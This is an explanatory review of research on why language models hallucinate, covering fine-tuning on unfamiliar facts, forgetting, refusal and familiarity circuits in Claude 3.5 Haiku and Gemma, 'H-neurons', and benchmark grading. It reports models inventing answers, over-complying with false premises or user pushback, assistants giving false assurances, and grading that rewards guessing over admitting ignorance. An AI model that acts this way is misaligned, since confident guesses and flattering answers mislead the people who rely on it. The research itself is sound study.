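$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning unknown examples that make up another tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

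Stopping training at the peak avoided nearly all the harm. Deleting the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference at that point, but helped considerably after 50 passes. However, when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, each task may have a different best stopping point.

The researchers also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. Multiplying the two figures gives correct answers to 36% of all questions, down from 43%, and wrong answers to 22%, down from 57%. The model became more reliable, partly by declining some questions it could have answered.

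Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also made the model less accurate on kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Accuracy on these questions fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds of question in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues saw this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. Their test could not confirm this, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model has lost a fact, failed to retrieve it or started guessing.

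### Forgetting in Qwen and Llama

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the problem as a form of forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it never got right. They held out another set of reliably known facts to see how the training affected the model's recall of them.

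Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in the training data, accuracy ended at 96%. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it ended at about 85% with the unknown facts and at least 95% without them. Accuracy fell more, by 18 to 19 points, on facts they had known less securely.

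If a model only needs to learn a format, developers can prevent it from learning new facts. Updating only the attention layers of Qwen 1.5B kept accuracy on held-out facts at 93%, and the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which other research links to storing facts, caused as much forgetting as updating the whole model. The appendices of the paper reporting these results are inconsistent about the attention layers. According to one, training the whole attention block was not enough to prevent forgetting, but the table in the next appendix shows that it was.

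### Self-distillation

To let a model learn new facts without losing old ones, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model serves as its teacher. They first fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a frozen copy. They then train on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities:

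$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual next-token penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The software computes both sets of probabilities at temperature $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

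The student can learn a new fact even though the teacher gives it a low probability. Suppose the training data places an invented town, Bergadena, in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy 50%, Spain 40% and Greece 10%. Ordinary training pushes Greece towards 100% and the others towards zero. With $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both set to 1, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and the training answer, at 55% for Greece, 25% for Italy and 20% for Spain. Greedy decoding now picks Greece, but the ratio of Italy to Spain is still 5 to 4.

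The table gives results for Qwen 1.5B. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty for changing the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
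| Known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the score fell about 2 points from its 93% peak instead of 15. It was still 5 points lower than with training on known facts alone.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the teacher assigned the highest probabilities at each position. This worked as well as the full version, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The protection therefore seems to come from preserving the probabilities of plausible rival answers.

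Other remedies are also meant to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on text the model generated itself can greatly reduce forgetting if the model has enough capacity, though most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. *MixSD* (2026) proposes training on answers that include the new information but stay close to what the model would have written.

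### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model may learn to give an answer even when it has not stored one. It may run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with stored facts about similar things.

To separate these, they taught Qwen 1.5B the countries of made-up places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and possible answers were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in every case. With a million made-up places, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 points when they were random identifiers.

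They also made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two tokens of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. With 10,000 places of each kind, forgetting increased with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the made-up places and of real cities:

| Place name | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
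| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are strong evidence against the capacity explanation, since the model stored a million facts about identifiers with little harm. They also count against the idea that the model learned a general habit of answering, because training on either kind of place taught it to answer questions about something it did not know. The model could still have learned a narrower habit of guessing about anything that looks like a town, which would not apply to identifiers.

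Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory. Each subject has an internal representation $k$, and each answer has a direction $u$ in the model's output. Learning that subject $j$ has answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for another subject $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises Greece's score for Milan, because the model represents both as towns. If enough such changes add up to overcome Italy's lead, the model will put Milan in Greece.

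The theory predicts the order of the rows in the table but does not account well for the number of facts. In the theory, accumulated interference depends on the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. With the similarities in the table, that product is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for ten thousand realistic names. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they did less than half as much as the names. The measured similarities may include a component common to all inputs, which would make the identifiers look closer to real cities than they are. Kaplan and colleagues describe their theory as qualitative.

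### Facts the model still holds

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell to about 10% after 150 steps of training on a new one. Briefly retraining the model on half of the old data made it much more accurate on the other half. Because the retraining didn't include the facts in that other half, the model must have kept most of them.

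Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar recovery in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a model about 2,000 of them in extra pre-training. They then fine-tuned the model using only unfamiliar people for one kind of fact, such as universities, and familiar people for the other kinds. Accuracy on that one kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people the model had known. The drop took only three passes through the data, so a short training run is not always safe.

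As the share of unfamiliar people grew, the model paid less attention to the person's name when producing its answer. Adding some examples about familiar people at the end of training restored attention and accuracy, and it helped even with kinds of fact that those examples did not cover. This suggests that the model still had much of the information but had stopped using the name properly. The harm spread more to tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, which lost 17% of their accuracy, than to tasks with the same meaning in different words, which lost 7%.

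The best evidence that lost access and real erosion can happen together comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, with the answers for each group drawn from a different half of a list. They then taught it about new people whose answers all came from the second half.

Recall for the first group collapsed to 12%. It then partly recovered while the model kept training on the same new people, and later slowly declined. At the lowest point, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half for 86% of the old facts. The model had shifted towards the second half of the list for everyone, which hid the old answers. Subtracting this common shift from the model's scores removed the collapse, but not the slow decline.

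They repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and real facts it already knew. Recall of those facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but kept falling when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. They then removed the single largest direction of change from each updated weight matrix, and the model could again recall most of the old facts in both cases. The edited model knew about a third of the new product facts and recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for an unedited model that had learned as many new ones, so the edit did more than undo the training.

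Interference and lost access are therefore compatible. Kaplan and colleagues note that interference may damage a model's access to a fact without erasing the fact. In their main test with made-up places, the new facts and the held-out ones had the same kind of answer. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, this led to slow erosion with little sudden collapse, so Kaplan and colleagues may have measured mostly this slow, lasting damage.

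Large models also store some facts they can't readily recall, whatever the cause. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on a test of factual knowledge were failures to recall something the model had stored. The model recalled some of these facts when it reasoned before answering.

### From quiz questions to assistants

Most of these experiments used small models and one-line answers, and many deliberately trained on far more unfamiliar facts than a developer would. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, which did not make the answers worse. But the test had only 229 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning ended 2.6 points below the base model, a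 difference of about six questions.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 30 cases of realistic further training. It counted the questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. Most earlier studies had suggested much more severe forgetting. However, the tests were multiple choice, and a model may recognise an answer that it can no longer produce unaided.

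For long answers, the best test is *Stick to What You Know*, by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026). They took 3,468 example conversations written by volunteers and used GPT-5 mini to split each response into separate claims. To check whether Qwen 3 4B knew a claim, they asked the base model five questions about it, twice each. About 79% of the factual claims passed. GPT-5 mini then removed the claims that failed, or replaced the whole response with a refusal if too little was left.

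When asked for biographies of 500 people, a model trained on the original responses refused four times, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims. The model trained on the rewritten responses refused 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims. It made about 2,000 unsupported claims, compared with about 9,000 for the first model, but it also made half as many supported claims.

In another experiment, Becker and colleagues made three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but different factual claims in the other responses. With only known claims, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims it refused 13, and with only unknown claims it refused 4. A learned habit is a more likely explanation for this difference than interference between facts. From the first set, the model could learn to answer when it had the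 knowledge and refuse when it didn't. In the other two, many responses went beyond its knowledge, so a lack of knowledge was no longer a good reason to refuse.

Later training can restore some of this caution. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B after each stage of its developers' post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and after preference training it refused 200. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised the number of refusals to 229, although such training can also reward guessing. Over the three stages, the share of supported claims rose from 31% to 52%.

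## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it knows a name

A model that gives Einstein's birthday but declines to give Adam Kalai's must treat the two names differently at some point in its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for that point in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that the model declines by default when it replies as an assistant, and that a familiar name switches this default off. This mechanism fails when the model recognizes the name but doesn't know the fact requested.

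### Features and circuits

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a person's first name. A circuit consists of features and the connections through which they raise or lower one another's activity, and it carries out part of a computation.

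To find features, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that approximates part of Haiku's network with 30 million features, few of them active at any one time. They labelled each feature by reading texts in which it was active. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the next token, and kept only the most important features. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

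The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they turned the Texas features down and California features up, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

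### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Haiku has no information about the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued as a base model would, with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. When they asked in chat format which sport he plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

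In the graph for the apology, sports features push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect. These features are active in texts where an assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. Features that respond to chat-format prompts activate them, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

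When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated more general features for known entities and known answers, and these suppressed the group of "can't answer" features.

Turning up the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, including chess. Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Both results fit the proposed circuit. But turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

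### A familiar name with a missing fact

The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku declined to name a paper.

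| Question | Known-answer features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Active | Weak or inactive | Correct |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No suppressing effect | Active | Declined |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declined |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | Wrong |

Turning up the known-answer features made Haiku invent a paper for Batson. Turning down the known-answer and known-entity features far enough made it decline to name one for Karpathy. The error therefore seems to come from recognising the name. Once the refusal is off, the model guesses, and a famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher.

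The known-answer features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a stricter threshold might have prevented this error. It might also have made Haiku decline questions it could answer, and four prompts are too few to find out.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. The replacement model leaves gaps where it fails to match Haiku. It also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so the graphs do not explain how Haiku came to attend to a particular word. Haiku's successors may handle unfamiliar names differently. The study is good evidence that this circuit can operate, but it does not measure how often the circuit operates.

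### Known names in Gemma and Llama

An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), had found similar features using many more names. The researchers collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

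They found features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For each feature, they measured how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}=f^{\text{unknown}}-f^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of names for which the feature is active on the last token. A feature that is active for 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for cities would rank low.

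The best features came from the middle layers. One responded to LeBron James and to the film *12 Angry Men*. Its counterpart responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, to "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These features came from base models, which have had no training to decline questions. To test whether they still mattered after fine-tuning, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B:

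$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

where $x$ is the model's activations, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. On 100 questions about unknown names, pushing along the unknown-name direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. Pushing along the known-name direction lowered it slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Preventing the network from writing to the unknown-name direction at all greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

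Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses a mechanism the base model already has. They also found that the unknown-name feature makes later attention heads attend less to the name, including heads that retrieve facts about it. The feature may therefore interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of control in Polish. Pushing activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%, and pushing unknown and invented names towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to 0%. Random pushes of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. However, the study used the same 42 names per condition to estimate the direction of these pushes and to test it.

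### Strong pushes and natural values

Ferrando and colleagues pushed the activation vector by about twice its own length. A push that large could trigger a refusal through pathways the model doesn't normally use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) therefore retested the two Gemma 2 2B features at values that occur naturally.

The original findings held up. On 800 new names, the known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-name feature did so with 0.75. (AUROC is the probability that a measure correctly ranks two random examples, one from each group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) On 400 questions about unknown names, the published push raised the rate of refusals and other admissions of ignorance from 33% to 79%.

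They then changed the unknown-name feature only on the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the extreme value that the published push reaches raised abstention by 12 points.

In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown names. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown name's feature value into the matching question about a known name should reproduce that gap if the feature causes it:

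$$\rho_{\text{install}}=\frac{\text{rise in abstention after copying}}{\text{natural gap in abstention}}$$

The rise was 3.4 points, or 12% of the gap. Che and Li also copied values in the opposite direction, from known to unknown names, to see how much of the gap disappeared. They repeated both tests with a broader signal, the average difference between the model's activations for known and unknown names.

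| Signal | Natural gap | Gap reproduced by adding the signal | Gap eliminated by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 27.7 points | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 27.7 points | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma | 27.7 points | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 points | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature effects was clearly different from zero. The average difference had a much larger effect, so familiarity does seem to influence abstention, but through activity spread over more than one feature. In Llama, adding the signal produced almost the full gap, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

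These tests change one token at one layer, so they may understate what a feature does. For comparison, Che and Li removed a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions. Refusals fell by 6 points when they removed it at one token and layer, and by 45 when they removed it everywhere. So Ferrando and colleagues' result from blocking the unknown-name direction throughout the network still stands, though it doesn't show that the feature acts at the name itself.

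A signal that researchers can read may not affect the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated real places from invented ones such as Norlandia. The direction pushed slightly against refusal, and removing it left the model's prediction for Norlandia essentially unchanged.

Other models may not decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen 3 1.7B. The model answered 30% correctly, answered 51% incorrectly and refused 19%. All 147 refused questions were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events named a year. The model refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei found no concentrated feature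 for inventing an answer, which fits a model that answers by default and declines only when something in the question prompts it to.

Kazei could also make Qwen begin its replies like refusals, but only about a third of those replies became actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, worked equally well. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. In this model, the direction seems to control how a reply opens and has little effect on what the model can recall.

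### H-neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For the tokens that contained the answer, they measured each neuron's contribution to its layer:

$$\text{contribution}_j=\frac{\lVert h_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

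Here $h_j$ is the output that neuron $j$ would produce alone and $h$ is the layer's total output. If their lengths are 0.2 and 10, the contribution is 2%. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that forces most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons, which made up less than one in a thousand neurons in each of the six models.

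The table gives the classifier's accuracy for four of the models and, in brackets, the accuracy of a classifier based on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
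| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

Gao and colleagues say the H-neurons did better than random neurons across all models and tests, but for Llama 3.1 8B the H-neurons did worse on invented things.

To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. The pattern was uneven in some models, and they acknowledge that strong amplification may push activations outside their normal range.

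They also claim that H-neurons arise in pre-training. Classifiers trained on the chat models predicted errors better than chance in all six of their base models, and in most models fine-tuning changed the H-neurons less than other neurons. This is good evidence that a signal of likely error exists before fine-tuning. It is consistent with the statistical argument that base models must guess some birthdays, but does not test it, because that argument is about how often a model errs, not which neurons are active when it does.

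*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) partly replicated these results in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Prediction worked well for trivia (an AUROC of 0.81 in Gemma 3 4B) and biomedical questions (0.97), but less well for questions from web searches (0.63). Changing the neurons had small effects. Switching off nine H-neurons reduced Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. In the medical model, switching off seven H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

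Switching off "hallucination neurons" made answers less accurate. The model may have declined to answer more often, and the scoring counted refusals as wrong. The neurons may also have other useful functions, but Cavus and colleagues did not test whether switching them off caused general damage.

The method also did not identify a unique set of neurons. Of 22 H-neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had not picked, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave only partly overlapping sets. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

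Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models in six subject areas. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.78 within a subject and 0.56, close to chance, when applied to a different one. Some of the tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or classifying the tone of financial news, don't test factual knowledge, so errors on them are not clearly hallucinations. Classifiers transferred better among the three sets of factual questions that Cavus and colleagues used, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.87. Models probably contain a signal that predicts many wrong factual answers, but it is spread over many interchangeable neurons and depends partly on the subject.

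### Why a familiar subject can still produce errors

The Karpathy error suggests that signals of this kind should work poorly for famous subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this with over 12,000 questions in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* In their example, a model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. Because of this association, the model answers "Chicago" when asked where he studied, which they count as correct, and also when asked where he was born, which is wrong.

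The researchers sorted wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name. For each question, they blocked the attention from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

| Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
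|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of methods that detect them | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusal rate after training to refuse them | 33% | 82% |

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Some of this similarity comes from the sorting, because errors counted as associated only if they relied on the name. But the researchers also found it in other measurements, such as the strength of the model's representation of the subject. They conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

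Associated errors, the hardest kind to detect, made up only 16% of all errors but about 29% of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views. For these subjects, the model answered 52% of questions correctly, made associated errors on 14% and made unassociated errors on 34%.

Models may have other signals of error. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to texts about undisclosed information, such as one about a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This feature is closer than name recognition to a signal of uncertainty about the answer, but it would still miss many errors.

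### Bullshit and indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for these errors. In their view, language models are designed to produce text that looks true, without regard to whether it is true, so their output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt explains, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit need not be false. Unlike a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, a bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing. By this reasoning, Haiku's correct answer about Michael Jordan is as much bullshit as its wrong answer about Karpathy.

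Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. In Liang and colleagues' summary, hard bullshit intentionally misleads the audience about the speaker's motives, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth. Hicks and colleagues hold that models clearly produce at least one of them. The claim that models produce soft bullshit is much easier to defend, since it requires no intention to mislead.

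The evidence from inside models counts against a strong version of this claim, that a model's output depends only on what sounds plausible. Pickleball was a plausible continuation for Michael Batkin, but in chat format Haiku declined to name a sport. Gemma also abstained much more often on unknown names than on known ones, and changing its internal signal of familiarity changed how often it abstained. The output of both models therefore depends partly on whether they have relevant knowledge.

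However, the signal mostly tracks familiarity, so the evidence does not show a concern for truth. Someone who spoke confidently about every famous person and kept quiet about everyone else would be more reliable than someone who made things up about everybody. But if they never checked what they said about the famous people, Frankfurt's complaint would still apply.

A model can also have a signal about truth and not use it, as Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants showed when they gave false assurances. Those assurances fit Frankfurt's definition better than the Karpathy error does, because Haiku may have had no better information to use.

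Another objection is that only an agent can be indifferent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that is not an agent, and that the real danger is simulated expertise. Hicks and colleagues could reply that soft bullshit describes how the text comes about and does not require a mind that could have cared. But "bullshit" then loses much of its moral force, since nobody, except perhaps the developers, is at fault for failing to care.

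*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames training, rather than the model itself, for bullshit, which it defines as statements driven by their effect on the audience instead of by evidence. It argues that training on human preferences produces such statements because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone. The paper calls this "structural indifference". Finding a familiarity signal inside a model does not refute this argument, because the signal could exist even if the reward did not depend on truth.

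Truth does play some part in the reward, although the paper claims it plays none. People who compare answers can mark them down for errors they notice, and some reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable answers. Google also included examples that encourage refusals in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data because they improved the model's factual accuracy. Training fails to favor truth mainly when nobody checks the answer or when a wrong guess scores no worse than an admission of ignorance.

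## OpenAI's o3 and training that rewards guessing

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that answered more questions about people correctly than its predecessor o1 but also gave false answers twice as often. OpenAI (2025) reported this in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its account of how it tested the models. The smaller o4-mini, released at the same time, did worse than both.

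The questions about people came from PersonQA, a test that OpenAI built around publicly available facts. A second test, SimpleQA, has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
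| SimpleQA: neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |

The card does not define the hallucination rate exactly. For o3 on SimpleQA, the rate and the accuracy add up to 100%, so both are probably shares of all questions. The "neither" rows are the remainder, presumably mostly questions the model declined to answer.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less about the world. It explained o3's result by saying that the model makes more claims overall, and so makes both more accurate claims and more false ones. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If the two models otherwise performed alike, about 41% of the extra answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers that o1 chose to give. But the explanation doesn't account for why o3 answered questions that o1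 would have declined, and OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The result is weak evidence against reasoning models in general. Two OpenAI models without a reasoning stage, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% and 19%, according to *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), and o1, which does reason, had the lowest rate of the five models.

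### A guess with a 10% chance

Kalai and colleagues argue that models in general keep guessing after post-training because it rarely teaches them to abstain. They say this is because most tests give developers no reason to want a model that abstains. This argument is separate from their birthday theorem, which covers only base models.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, and even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 on average, while abstaining scores 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

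Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the others also use language models as graders, and these graders may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

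Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination tests will solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One special test is enough to remove that habit, because dropping the word barely affects a model's scores on other tests, but a model that abstains from answering loses points on nearly all of them.

They propose to write a confidence threshold $t$ into the questions of existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, since a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

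$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$ a mistake costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score for answering at different levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Mistake costs 1 point (t = 0.5) | Mistake costs 3 points (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
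| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

This kind of grading would change the ranking of OpenAI's models. Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 scores 59 points and o1 scores 47 when mistakes carry no penalty. With a 3-point penalty for each mistake, o1 would score −1 and o3 would score −40. The two would tie at a threshold of about 41%, which is also the estimated accuracy of o3's extra answers. Neither model was told about penalties, though, and both might have answered fewer questions if they had been.

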